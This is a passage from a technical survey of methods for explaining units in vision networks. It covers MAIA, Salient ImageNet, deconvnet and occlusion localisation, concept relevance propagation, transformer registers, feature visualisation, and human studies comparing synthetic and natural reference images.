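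MAIA often begins with a tool that returns the 15 ImageNet images that activate a unit most. Other tools generate images from a written prompt, edit existing images, and measure the unit's activation on the results. If the top images show pets wearing bow ties, for example, MAIA can generate a child wearing a bow tie, or replace the bow tie with a plain shirt, and measure whether the activation changes. It repeats this until it settles on a description.

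Rott Shaham and colleagues tested the descriptions by using them to predict activations on new images. They took 100 units from each of three networks and also asked human experts to describe a quarter of these units using the same tools. For each description from MAIA, MILAN or an expert, a language model wrote seven prompts for images that should activate the unit and seven for images that should not. Another copy of the model then picked, from all 42 prompts, the seven that best fitted each description and the seven that fitted it least, and an image generator made images from them.

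Pooling the prompts helps catch incomplete descriptions. If a unit responds to trains and dogs but a description mentions only trains, the model may pick a dog picture as one that should not activate the unit, and the high activation will count against the description. On this test, MAIA's descriptions did better than MILAN's for all three networks and were often about as good as the experts'.

Nobody knows for certain what a real unit detects, so Rott Shaham and colleagues also built 85 artificial units with behaviour they specified themselves, such as one that responds to trains or instruments. They then asked people which of two descriptions was closer to the specification. People preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's 73% of the time and to an expert's 53% of the time, which is close to an even split. The artificial units respond only to fairly simple concepts that an existing object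 detector can find, so real units may well be harder to describe.

MAIA's descriptions were less accurate when it could use only top images, or only generated ones, than when it had both. So top patches are a good source of hypotheses, but testing those hypotheses improves the labels. However, the image editor used in the tests sometimes removed the wrong object or changed too much. Rott Shaham and colleagues also warn that MAIA still needs human supervision because it can look for evidence that confirms its first guess or draw conclusions from too few images.

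*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reported a less favourable comparison for MAIA. Oikarinen and colleagues measured how well a label predicts a unit's activations across all images, including those that activate it weakly. Workers marked which images contained the labelled concept, and the researchers calculated the correlation between these marks and the activations. Across 200 units from two networks, MAIA averaged 0.12. CLIP-Dissect, an older and simpler method that matches units to words using an image-and-text model, averaged 0.16, and the best method averaged 0.19. Oikarinen and colleagues think that methods like MAIA focus too much on the highest activations and produce labels that are too specific. MAIA was also expensive, at about $65 for 100 units in one network and $116 in the other.

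Later systems have kept MAIA's basic design. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes SAIA, which can use newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and can reuse results from earlier experiments when it writes new code. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) applies the same cycle of guessing and testing to neurons in the monkey visual system, using a computer model in place of the neurons.

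*AnyBottle* (2026) uses a MAIA agent to label the features of a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features out of many. The agent looks at top images, runs small experiments with one to three prompts or edits at a time, and must answer after 25 rounds. The agent's instructions include a version for models that run on a researcher's own computers. Oikarinen and colleagues had found that three openly available models couldn't reliably write working code when used with MAIA, so the local version is a practical improvement if its labels are as good.

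### Finding features a classifier should not rely on

A classifier can get the right answer for a bad reason. Photographs of plasters often include fingers, so a network may learn to treat fingers as evidence for the class "band aid". Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, call a feature spurious if it tends to appear with the object but isn't part of it, and core if it is always part of the object. They used top-ranked images to find out which kind a network had learned.

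Singla and Feizi took units from the last layer before classification in an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Adversarial training makes a network resistant to small, deliberate changes to its input, and earlier work had found that units in such networks often correspond to things people recognise. The layer has 2,048 units, too many to inspect for every class. So for each class, they multiplied each unit's average activation on images the network assigned to that class by the weight connecting the unit to the class, and kept the five units with the highest results.

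For each unit, workers on Mechanical Turk saw the class's five most activating images, each with a heatmap showing where the unit was active. They also saw a description of the class and versions of the images altered to increase the activation. The altered images helped when a heatmap covered two things. One heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered image made it clear that the unit responded to the wires. Five workers decided whether the unit responded to the main object, a separate object or the background, and the majority answer determined whether the feature was labeled core or spurious.

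Singla and Feizi asked workers to judge 1,160 pairs of a class and a unit, covering 232 ImageNet classes. Workers judged 160 of the pairs to be spurious, and 93 classes had at least one spurious feature. This took far less work than labelling the features by hand, because people looked at only five images for each pair. The judgments are useful only if they also apply to other images, so Singla and Feizi took the 65 images of each class that activated the unit most, about 5% of the class's training images, and asked workers to compare the highest five with the lowest five. In 95% of cases, the heatmaps highlighted the same thing in both sets.

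Singla and Feizi then used the heatmaps to test a second network, an ordinary ResNet-50, by adding a small amount of noise to the highlighted regions. For the class "drake", noise on any of the spurious regions lowered accuracy by more than 40%, while noise on any of the core regions lowered it by less than 5%, so the network was relying much more on the surroundings than on the duck. The features they had found in the first network's top images also affected the second network's decisions.

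*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the study to all 1,000 classes. Workers judged 630 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs to be spurious. These pairs came from 357 classes, and in 15 classes all five features were spurious. The new check went further down the ranking, to the top 260 images of a class, about 20% of them. The heatmaps still highlighted the same thing for 96% of the core features, but only 87% of the spurious ones.

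One of the units in the later study probably responds to mountains. It is a core feature for the classes "volcano" and "valley" but a spurious one for "marmot" and "ski", so knowing what a unit detects is not enough to tell whether the network should use it. Each label also applies to only one class, because Singla and colleagues ranked images within one class at a time. A unit that highlights mountains in nearly all of its top marmot pictures could respond to something different in pictures of other classes.

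## Which part of a patch drives the unit

To name what a unit detects, a person or a model has to decide which part of each top patch activated it. The patch alone doesn't show this, because it covers the whole area that could have affected the unit. In the higher layers, this area is big enough to include a dog, the lawn behind it and part of a fence. If every patch contains a dog, a reader will probably say "dog", even if the unit responds to the lawn.

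Zeiler and Fergus examined a layer-5 channel whose nine top patches seem to have little in common, because the foreground objects are all different. When they traced the activations back to the pixels, they found that the channel was responding to the grass in the background. Someone who saw only the patches might have concluded that the channel had no clear meaning.

Methods for narrowing down which part of a patch drives a unit differ mainly in whether they change the image and measure the effect on the unit's activation, or infer the region from the network's internal values.

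### Tracing an activation back to pixels

Zeiler and Fergus found the grass with a deconvnet, which runs the network's operations in reverse. It first sets every activation in the layer to zero except the one under study. Then it repeats three steps for each layer on the way down:

1. **Unpool.** Max pooling can't be undone exactly, so the deconvnet records where the maximum in each window was, in what Zeiler and Fergus call switches. If the largest of four numbers was in the top right of its window, the value coming down goes to the top right and the other three places get zero.
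2. **Rectify.** Negative values become zero, as they do on the way up.
3. **Filter.** Each value spreads over the inputs below in proportion to the kernel's weights. With weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, a value of 4 sends down 8, −4 and 2.

The result at the bottom of the network is a small picture in which the parts that contributed most to the activation should stand out. It looks like a piece of the original photograph because the switches come from that photograph.

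### When the projection redraws the photograph

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argue in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that the deconvnet mostly recovers parts of the input image, whichever output it starts from, so its reconstructions can resemble the patch without showing what drives the unit. They make the same argument about guided backpropagation, a related method that additionally blocks the signal wherever a unit was inactive in the forward pass.

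Their argument starts with a network whose weights are random, so that it has learned nothing. Take a patch of two pixels with values (1, 0), and four filters:

| Filter | Response to the patch | Active after rectification? |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | yes |
| (1, −1) | 1 | yes |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | no |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | no |

Guided backpropagation adds up the active filters, using only positive weights from the layer above. If both weights are 1, the sum is (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), which is the original patch at twice the brightness. The filters are active because they point roughly in the direction of the patch, and their other components cancel out. The ordinary gradient also allows negative weights. With weights of 1 and −1, it gives (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2), which looks nothing like the patch.

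A deconvnet doesn't drop the inactive filters, so without pooling it would add up all four and get (0, 0). But max pooling usually selects positions where the response was positive, so the switches have nearly the same effect as dropping the inactive filters. Experiments by Nie and colleagues support this. In a random three-layer network, the deconvnet produced only noise from a photograph of a cat until they added max pooling, which made the cat recognisable. In a random VGG-16, a much deeper network, it reproduced the photograph in fine detail.

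Training changes the result somewhat, because the lower layers of a trained network filter out some parts of the image, such as areas without edges, and the deconvnet redraws only what is left. But this filtering hardly depends on which output is studied. Across 10,000 ImageNet images, projections from two randomly chosen classes differed much less with the deconvnet than with the ordinary gradient. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as "busby", and the deconvnet's picture barely changed.

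*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) reports a similar result for guided backpropagation. The experiment replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down, and recomputed the map each time. Maps based on the gradient changed, but those from guided backpropagation stayed the same for every network and dataset tested, so they can't have been showing what the network had learned.

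*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) partly defends guided backpropagation. It treats these checks as a causal comparison between two networks, which other factors can confound. On a set of specially designed tasks, guided backpropagation did as well as the ordinary gradient in a modified version of the check.

It is unclear how much of this applies to the grass channel. Nie and colleagues studied projections from class outputs. They extend the argument to hidden units in the first fully connected layer, but they show weights for only two of these units, and they didn't test units in convolutional layers. A projection from a convolutional unit passes through the same kinds of steps, so some redrawing seems likely. But if the deconvnet had simply redrawn each patch, the foreground objects, which have plenty of edges, should have appeared as well. The grass result is probably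 right, although a deconvnet picture alone is weak evidence for it.

### Covering the image one square at a time

A more direct approach is to cover part of the image and measure the activation again. Zeiler and Fergus did this to check their deconvnet projections. They moved a grey square across three photographs and recorded the total activation of the strongest layer-5 channel for each. The activation dropped sharply when the square covered the region shown in the projection, which supports the projections for these channels. But the sample is very small and includes only the strongest channel for each photograph.

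In two of the photographs, the strongest channel and the classification depended on different parts of the image. In a picture of a car, the channel responded to text on the bodywork, while the classification depended most on a wheel. In the other, the channel responded to people's faces, while the classification depended on a dog.

Zhou and colleagues used covering to measure the empirical receptive field, the part of the image that measurably affects a unit. They took the images that activated a unit most and made many copies of each, covering a different 11 × 11 pixel square in every copy. Neighbouring positions of the square were 3 pixels apart. An image 227 pixels wide has (227 − 11) / 3 + 1 = 73 positions in each direction, or 5,329 in all, which is consistent with the roughly 5,000 copies per image they report.

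They ran every copy through the network and recorded how much the unit's activation changed. Plotting these changes by position gives a discrepancy map, which is high wherever covering the image changed the activation a lot. The pattern that activates a unit can be anywhere in an image, so they shifted each map to centre it on the position of the unit's highest activation. They then averaged the shifted maps to get the unit's empirical receptive field.

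| Layer | Width from the architecture | Measured width, scene network | Measured width, object network | Measured share of the area, scene network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 | 88% |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 31% |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 | 28% |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 | 21% |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 | 14% |

(Widths are in pixels. The last column assumes square fields, as Zhou and colleagues do.)

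A crop of a pool5 unit's whole receptive field therefore covers about seven times the area that measurably affects the unit. The gap is much smaller in the lower layers. The widths are almost the same in the two networks, although they learned different tasks, so the architecture probably determines most of the shrinkage. However, widths vary a lot between individual units, with a spread of about 20 pixels either side of the average at pool5.

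Covering one region at a time can understate a pattern's importance when the pattern appears twice in an image. Suppose a unit takes the larger of two responses, 8 from a dog's left eye and 7.5 from its right. Covering the left eye lowers the activation only to 7.5, and covering the right eye doesn't lower it at all, so the eyes hardly seem to matter on the resulting map. Covering both at once would show that they do. A larger square is more likely to cover both eyes, but it locates the pattern less precisely.

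The covering square also adds its own edges and colour to the image, and a unit could respond to those. The method is slow, because studying one unit with 20 images takes about 100,000 runs of the network, whereas a deconvnet needs one pass up and one pass down per image.

### Enlarging the activation map

The method that takes the least compute requires no extra runs of the network. A channel's activations already form a grid over the image, so one can stretch the grid to the image's size and draw a box around the highest values.

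Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, do this in ProtoPNet, a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. Its last convolutional layer produces a 7 × 7 grid, with a list of numbers at each position. The network also stores 10 such lists, called prototypes, for each species, and each prototype is an exact copy of the list at one position in a training image. For a new photograph, a prototype unit computes the squared distance *d*² between its prototype and the list at each position, and converts it into a similarity score:

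$$\text{similarity} = \log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \epsilon}$$

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The score is high when the two lists are close. In one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the best match scored 3.954 for a prototype of a clay-coloured sparrow's head and 1.447 for a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head.

To show which part of the training photograph a prototype stands for, Chen and colleagues enlarge the 7 × 7 grid of scores to 224 × 224 pixels. They then draw the smallest rectangle that contains every pixel scoring at or above the enlarged map's 95th percentile.

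This rule largely fixes the size of the box in advance. Five per cent of 224 × 224 pixels is about 2,500 pixels, or a square 50 pixels wide, so the box can hardly be smaller than that even if the unit responds only to a bird's eye. It can easily be larger, because if the top pixels form two groups in opposite corners, the smallest rectangle around them is the whole photograph.

More seriously, the box shows where the activation is high, which may not be where its cause is. Each cell in the 7 × 7 grid corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide, but its receptive field is many times wider, so pixels well outside the square can affect it. In convolutional networks the two locations usually roughly match, because each layer works on neighbouring positions and pixels near the centre of a receptive field matter most. But the method doesn't check this for individual images. Network Dissection's scores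 have the same weakness because they also rely on enlarged maps.

### Dividing up the output

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, object that enlarged maps are blurry and work only for convolutional layers. Their method, usually shortened to CRP, also works backwards through the network, but it follows a different rule from the deconvnet. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the score for one class and divides it among the units that produced it. Each unit then divides its share, called its relevance, among its own inputs:

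$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

Here *R<sub>j</sub>* is the relevance of unit *j*, *z<sub>ij</sub>* is input *i*'s contribution to the unit's weighted sum, and *z<sub>j</sub>* is that sum. If two inputs contributed 6 and 2, and the unit has a relevance of 4, the inputs receive 3 and 1. In this basic form, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, down to the pixels.

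An LRP map combines the contributions of all channels. CRP separates them by setting the relevance of every channel in a chosen layer to zero, except the one under study, and then propagating the remaining relevance back to the pixels. The resulting map shows where that channel contributed to the class score, and the sum of its values shows how much. In one example, a channel for fur contributed more to the score for "dog" than a channel for eyes did. The combined map made the eyes seem more important because the eye channel's relevance was concentrated on a few pixels, which made them brighter.

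To find what activates a channel regardless of class, Achtibat and colleagues start from the channel's activations instead of the class score. They crop each top image to the receptive field of the most active unit, compute the map, and black out everything below 40% of the map's highest value. One set of top images included a bird with a red spot on its head and a drilling machine throwing off blue sparks. The maps highlighted stripes on the bird's breast and the thin, hair-like shape of some sparks. Achtibat and colleagues admit that the bright colours had misled them too.

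They also tested whether people could use the explanations. They trained two networks, one of which had learned to rely on a black border around the image, and asked 25 participants per method whether the border had affected a prediction. With CRP, participants recognised the border's influence 89.1% of the time and its absence 72.6% of the time. The next best method, Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heatmap for a class, scored 74.9% and 52.6%. This is good evidence that the explanations help people understand decisions, but it doesn't test whether a highlighted region caused a unit's activation.

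A crisp map that follows the outline of an object doesn't prove that the method has found what drives the unit. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports that LRP maps for a VGG network still showed the outline of a bird after the weights in several blocks of layers were randomized. Those maps explained class scores rather than single channels, and LRP's rule has several versions, so the result may not fully apply to CRP.

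### Ranking images by relevance

Achtibat and colleagues also use CRP to choose the images, ranking them by a unit's relevance to the output instead of by its activation. They call this Relevance Maximization. The two rankings can differ because a later layer may cancel out a strong activation.

Suppose a unit in the next layer subtracts unit 2's output from unit 1's and rectifies the result. For simplicity, its relevance equals its output.

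| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Difference | Output | Relevance of unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 10 | 12 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Image B | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | (4 / 3) × 3 = 4 |

Ranking by activation puts image A first for unit 1, even though unit 1 had no effect on the output for that image. Ranking by relevance puts image B first.

In a real network, activation and relevance can be only loosely related. For one channel in a ResNet, Achtibat and colleagues found a correlation of 0.111 between average activation and average relevance at each position. For a single strongly active unit, the correlation across images was 0.547. They don't give a figure for the whole network.

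The images that most activated one channel in VGG-16 included brightly coloured cars, bananas and artichokes. Eight of the ten classes that activated it most on average were vehicles. When classes were ranked by relevance instead, the top three were "alligator", "limousine" and "crocodile". The channel seems to respond to coarse patterns, including the surface of an artichoke, but the network uses it largely to recognise reptile scales. It was the second most relevant channel in its layer for the top alligator image, with 5.1% of the total relevance, but 27th for the ambulance image that activated it most, with 0.8%.

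Another channel's most activating images showed thin white lines, such as spiders' webs and whiskers, while its most relevant images mostly showed writing. The writing included faint watermarks on training photographs of safes, whistles, mops and can openers. The network was using these watermarks as a clue to the class, which would have been hard to discover from the activation ranking.

Relevance rankings also depend less than activation rankings on whether one takes the maximum or the sum over a channel's positions. For one channel, both relevance rankings and the ranking by summed activation gave scenes of the sea, but the ranking by maximum activation gave mostly dogs' legs. For another, both relevance rankings and the ranking by maximum activation gave bow ties and neckties, but the ranking by summed activation gave round shapes and the colour orange.

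The activation ranking still shows what a unit responds to, while the relevance ranking shows where that response matters for a particular output. A researcher who wants to know what the unit detects needs to know about the bananas as well as the alligators. Achtibat and colleagues suggest looking at both rankings.

### Location in transformers

The source of an activation is harder to identify in a vision transformer, because attention mixes information between tokens at every layer. By the upper layers, the token for a square of sky may contain a lot of information about the bird next to it, so a unit active at that token could be responding to the sky, the bird or both.

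Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found an extreme form of this in several large models. A small number of tokens, mostly in plain background areas, had unusually large values. They trained simple classifiers on single tokens and found that the unusual ones contained less information than ordinary tokens about their own square, but more about what the whole image showed. The models seemed to be using uninformative squares to store information about the whole image. When they trained models with a few extra tokens, called registers, that belonged to no square, the unusual background tokens disappeared.

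Activation maps can therefore mislead in models without registers. If a unit responds to information about the whole image, its map may show a bright spot on an empty wall, and a person or language model labeling the unit may conclude that it detects walls. The maps that Dravid and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 could have this problem, although the accompanying uncropped images make such mistakes less likely.

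Covering parts of the image still works, because it requires no assumptions about the network's internals. Covering a whole square at a time also takes fairly little compute, since an image with 14 × 14 squares needs only 196 runs. To check the bright spot on the wall, one can cover that square and then the furniture. If the activation falls only when the furniture is covered, the information came from the furniture.

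### Testing whether a region causes the activation

To show that a region causes an activation, a researcher has to change the region and leave the rest of the image alone. For the grass channel, the test might look like this, with invented activations:

| Image | Activation if grass is the cause | Activation if the unit needs grass and an animal |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph of a dog on a lawn | 10 | 10 |
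| Grass covered | 1 | 2 |
| Dog covered | 9 | 3 |
| An equally large area of fence covered | 10 | 10 |
| Everything except the grass covered | 9 | 3 |
| The same grass pasted into a street scene without animals | 8 | 2 |

Covering the grass shows whether it is necessary for the activation, and covering everything else shows whether it is sufficient. Covering the fence is a control, in case covering any large area lowers the activation. Pasting the grass into another scene helps check whether the result depends on something peculiar to the first photograph. The researcher should also repeat the test with different fillings, such as grey, blur and random texture, because a unit might respond to the filling itself.

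Zeiler and Fergus carried out only the covering part of this test. MAIA's image edits come closer to the full version.

The same test could settle which localisation method works best. Each method would highlight the same number of pixels in the same images, for a large random sample of units. The best method's pixels would lower the activation most when covered and preserve most of it when everything else is covered. For some units, no single region would drive the activation. MILAN's unit for grass near animals, for example, would probably respond strongly only when both are present, as in the last column of the table.

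## Natural patches or synthetic images

Covering or editing part of a photograph shows what a unit needs in that photograph, but someone has to guess which part to change. Some researchers prefer to start from random noise instead of a photograph and adjust the pixels until the unit responds strongly. This procedure, called activation maximisation or feature visualisation, produces a synthetic image. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the core idea in 2009. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) refined it in *Feature Visualization*, and other researchers later tested that version on people.

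### Causes and the things that occur beside them

Suppose a unit responds to dogs' eyes. Its top patches will show eyes, but also snouts, ears and fur, because photographs of dogs' eyes nearly always include them. A reader can't tell from the patches whether the unit needs the whole face to activate. Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation solves this problem because it "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes".

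The argument depends on how the optimisation works. For each pixel, a program calculates a derivative, which is how much the unit's activation would rise if the pixel's value rose slightly. It changes every pixel a little in the direction that increases the activation, runs the new image through the network, and repeats. Olah and colleagues used 2,560 steps. If fur has no effect on the unit, the changes should not add fur, and the finished image should show an eye and little else. Singla and Feizi used the same idea to alter the photograph of the cougar and the wires.

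Optimisation is also more flexible than searching a fixed collection of photographs. A researcher can start from one image and find how it would have to change to activate a second unit as well. The target can be a single unit or a whole channel, as in ranking, and Olah and colleagues mostly used channels.

### Why the optimisation needs regularisation

Maximising the activation alone produces noise and fine, meaningless patterns to which the network responds strongly, rather than an eye. Olah and colleagues don't fully understand why, but they think strides and pooling are partly responsible, because these operations leave a checkerboard pattern in the derivatives. The meaningless patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images deliberately changed in small ways to make a network give a wrong answer.

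The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for looking unnatural. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, write the goal as finding the image

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left(\Phi_{l,j}(x) - R_\theta(x)\right)$$

where Φ<sub>l,j</sub>(*x*) is the activation of unit *j* in layer *l* for image *x*, and *R<sub>θ</sub>* is the penalty, or regulariser. One common penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. In a row of four pixels, the pattern (1, 0, 1, 0) has a penalty of 3, and (1, 1, 0, 0) has a penalty of 1. If their activations are 5 and 4, the first pattern wins without the penalty, but the second wins with it, by 3 to 2.

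This kind of penalty suppresses noise, but it also discourages real edges. Another approach is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before every step, so that a pattern gains little if it works only at exact pixel positions. Olah and colleagues used shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 5 degrees. The strongest approach is a learned prior, usually a second network trained on real images that restricts the search to pictures resembling them.

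Regularisation weakens the argument about causes. Olah and colleagues place these methods on a spectrum from unrestricted optimisation to searching a dataset. Towards the dataset end, the images become more realistic, but misleading correlations are more likely to return. With a learned prior, it can be unclear whether a detail comes from the unit or from the prior. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) gives the example of a face that appears because the image generator is good at making faces. Similarly, fur around a synthetic eye might appear only because the prior has learned what usually surrounds eyes.

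### Showing a unit's variety

A single synthetic image also shows only one thing that activates the unit, whereas nine top patches can show several. Starting again from different noise doesn't help much. Erhan and colleagues found that different starting points usually led to the same image. Olah and colleagues concede that photographs have a big advantage here. A researcher can find varied examples in a dataset, including some that activate the unit only moderately.

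Nguyen and colleagues used natural images to decide where each optimisation should start. For a hidden unit, they took the 1,000 images or patches that activated it most, out of 50,000 validation images. They sorted these into groups with similar activations in the unit's own layer, averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each group, and started one optimisation from each average. Each result is meant to show one facet of the unit, meaning one kind of image that activates it.

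The method worked well for output units, each of which stands for a class, with groups drawn from that class's training images. For "bell pepper", it produced separate pictures of red, yellow and green peppers, whereas older methods tended to mix parts of different peppers in one picture. For "grocery store", it produced pictures of rows of fruit and vegetables and of a shop front seen from the car park. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that units in all layers have several facets, and that those in higher layers have more.

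However, the researcher chooses the number of groups in advance (ten for the class units), so the number of pictures doesn't show how many facets a unit has. Starting from averaged photographs also brings back things that merely occur beside the object. The pictures for "fishing reel" include fish on grass and people fishing at sea. The network may use these as clues, but they could also be left over from the starting images.

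Olah and colleagues instead optimised several images together, with a term that favours differences between them. For one channel, ordinary optimisation gave an image that looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. The varied images included some without eyes, which suggested that the channel mostly responds to the texture of fur. The top-activating photographs were broadly consistent with this, and one showed a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur. But the term that favours differences can also add unrelated details, including eyes.

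Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, argue that the full set of images that strongly activate a unit is more informative than the single best one. Their example is the complex cell, a neuron in the visual cortex that responds to stripes of a certain angle and width wherever the light and dark bands fall. In a realistic model of such a cell, every position of the bands gives more than 80% of the maximum activation, but one position activates the cell slightly more than the rest. Activation maximisation finds only that position, so the cell wrongly appears to need the bands to be exactly there.

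They therefore optimise a batch of images *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x<sub>n</sub>* to maximise

$$\sum_i y(x_i) + \alpha \sum_i \log P(x_i) + \lambda \min_{i \neq j} d(x_i, x_j)$$

Here *y* is the unit's activation, *P* is the probability of the image under a model of natural images, and *d* is the distance between two images, measured by the activations in the layer below. The last term depends only on the two most similar images in the batch. An average distance would work less well, because the images could form two very different groups and still have a high average. For each unit, Cadena and colleagues used the largest λ that kept the average activation above 90% of the maximum.

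In a fairly early layer of VGG-19, this at least doubled the distance between the two most similar images for every unit, and increased it up to 100-fold for some. Units in a network with random weights allowed much less variety, so training must produce most of it. One trained unit responded to a dark grid on a lighter background, whatever the position or angle of the lines. These results concern textures and simple shapes, though, and the layers that detect whole objects may be harder to describe this way.

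### Predicting which image activates a channel more

Olah and colleagues supported their case with examples. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, measured whether synthetic images help people predict what a channel will do. The study used Inception V1 (GoogLeNet), the network Olah and colleagues had studied, and their method for making synthetic images.

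In each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that activated a channel strongly and nine that activated it weakly. The references were either all photographs or all synthetic images. The participant also saw two new photographs, one from near the top of the channel's ranking and one from near the bottom, and had to choose the one that activated the channel more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and participants who saw no references scored close to that.

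| Experiment | Reference images | Correct with natural images | Correct with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 10 participants | nine strong and nine weak | 92 ± 2% | 82 ± 4% |
| Second, 23 participants | nine strong and nine weak | 91 ± 3% | 72 ± 4% |
| Second, 23 participants | one strong | 73 ± 4% | 65 ± 5% |

(The margins are two standard errors.)

Synthetic images clearly helped, but photographs helped more. This surprised Borowski and colleagues, who had included photographs only as a simple baseline. In the first experiment, participants were also more confident with photographs, and when they answered correctly, they were about 3.7 seconds faster on average. The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction, because the gap with all 18 references was 10 points in one experiment and 19 in the other.

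People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't, so lack of expertise doesn't explain the result. Photographs still did better for channels picked because their synthetic images were easy to interpret, so a poor choice of channels doesn't explain it either.

One objection is that the test favours photographs because the two images to choose between are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want explanations of how units behave on natural images. This is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the argument about causes, because participants can score well on this task with a mistaken idea of the cause. For example, if a unit responds to dogs' eyes, a participant who wrongly concludes from the photographs that it responds to dogs' faces will still correctly choose a photograph of a dog over one of a car.

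The other main limit is that the two photographs came from opposite extremes of the ranking. Borowski and colleagues chose them this way to find the best performance people could achieve, and they warn that the result may not hold for less extreme images. People could tell the top of a ranking from the bottom with 92% accuracy, but they might not be able to order two images with similar activations.

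### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Prompted by comments from reviewers and audiences, the same group tested the argument about causes more directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021). Someone who knows what causes a unit to activate should be able to predict how its activation changes when part of the image is hidden.

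Zimmermann and colleagues took photographs that strongly activated a channel of the same network and covered part of each with a 90 × 90 pixel square. They kept two copies of each photograph, one with the square placed where it left the activation highest and one where it left it lowest. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the channel more. Each of the five conditions had 50 crowd workers, and each worker saw only one kind of reference image.

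| What participants saw, or what rule a program followed | Correct |
|---|---|
| No reference images | 60 ± 3% |
| Nine synthetic images | 67 ± 4% |
| Other references: natural, partly blurred natural, or mixed natural and synthetic | 66% to 67% |
| Rule: choose the copy that hides less of the main object | 63% |
| Rule: choose the copy whose square hides the plainer area | 63% |

A survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), defines the utility of an explanation as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. Synthetic images raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points, and the alternatives raised it by 6 or 7. Even without references, participants did better than chance, probably because they could guess that the main object mattered. Two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 points better than the crowd workers, so the workers'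 carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores.

This is the strongest evidence against the claim that synthetic images isolate causes in a way people can use. If they did, they should have been much more helpful than photographs in this task. But photographs also lost their advantage, probably because the task had changed, since crowd workers still did better with photographs when the group repeated the earlier task online. Photographs may have done well in the earlier task partly because they resembled the images participants had to choose between, rather than because they made the cause clearer.

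The test uses a large square that can cover an eye, a snout and some fur at once, so the test doesn't show whether participants have correctly separated these features. In some trials, the two copies also had similar activations, and participants tended to do better when the difference was larger. A finer test might still favour synthetic images for some units.

### Newer and larger networks

Both studies used a single network from 2014, and newer ones might have units that are easier to understand. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) gave crowd workers the original task, with two different photographs, for 767 units from nine networks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about 1 million ImageNet images and others on 400 million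 captioned images. More than 1,900 people took part, and about 30 did the task for each unit.

With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, and the most modern designs were slightly harder. People also did better with photographs than with synthetic images in every network where the researchers compared the two.

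They had thought that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 might be an exception. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to the fine patterns that spoil unrestricted optimisation. Synthetic images helped people much more with this network than with an ordinary ResNet-50, but photographs were still far more helpful. The improvement fits Olah and colleagues' explanation of the noise, and it shows that the quality of synthetic images depends on the network as well as the method.

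Researchers had developed most of the method's settings on GoogLeNet, which matters for the comparison. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network, but they didn't revisit all the other settings. For vision transformers, they found no generally accepted way to make synthetic images and rejected one published method because one of its steps seemed hard to justify. They also cite *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) as showing that synthetic images can be misleading.

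Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task harder on two of the networks by choosing less extreme photographs. People did much worse even when the photographs came from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, and with synthetic references they were close to chance. The references had not changed, so recognising a unit's strongest images hardly helps people predict its other responses.

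### Replacing people with a similarity score

Testing every unit of GoogLeNet on people would cost around $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaces the participants with a program. It solves the same task by measuring how similar the two new photographs are to the references, using DreamSim, a model trained to match people's judgements of image similarity.

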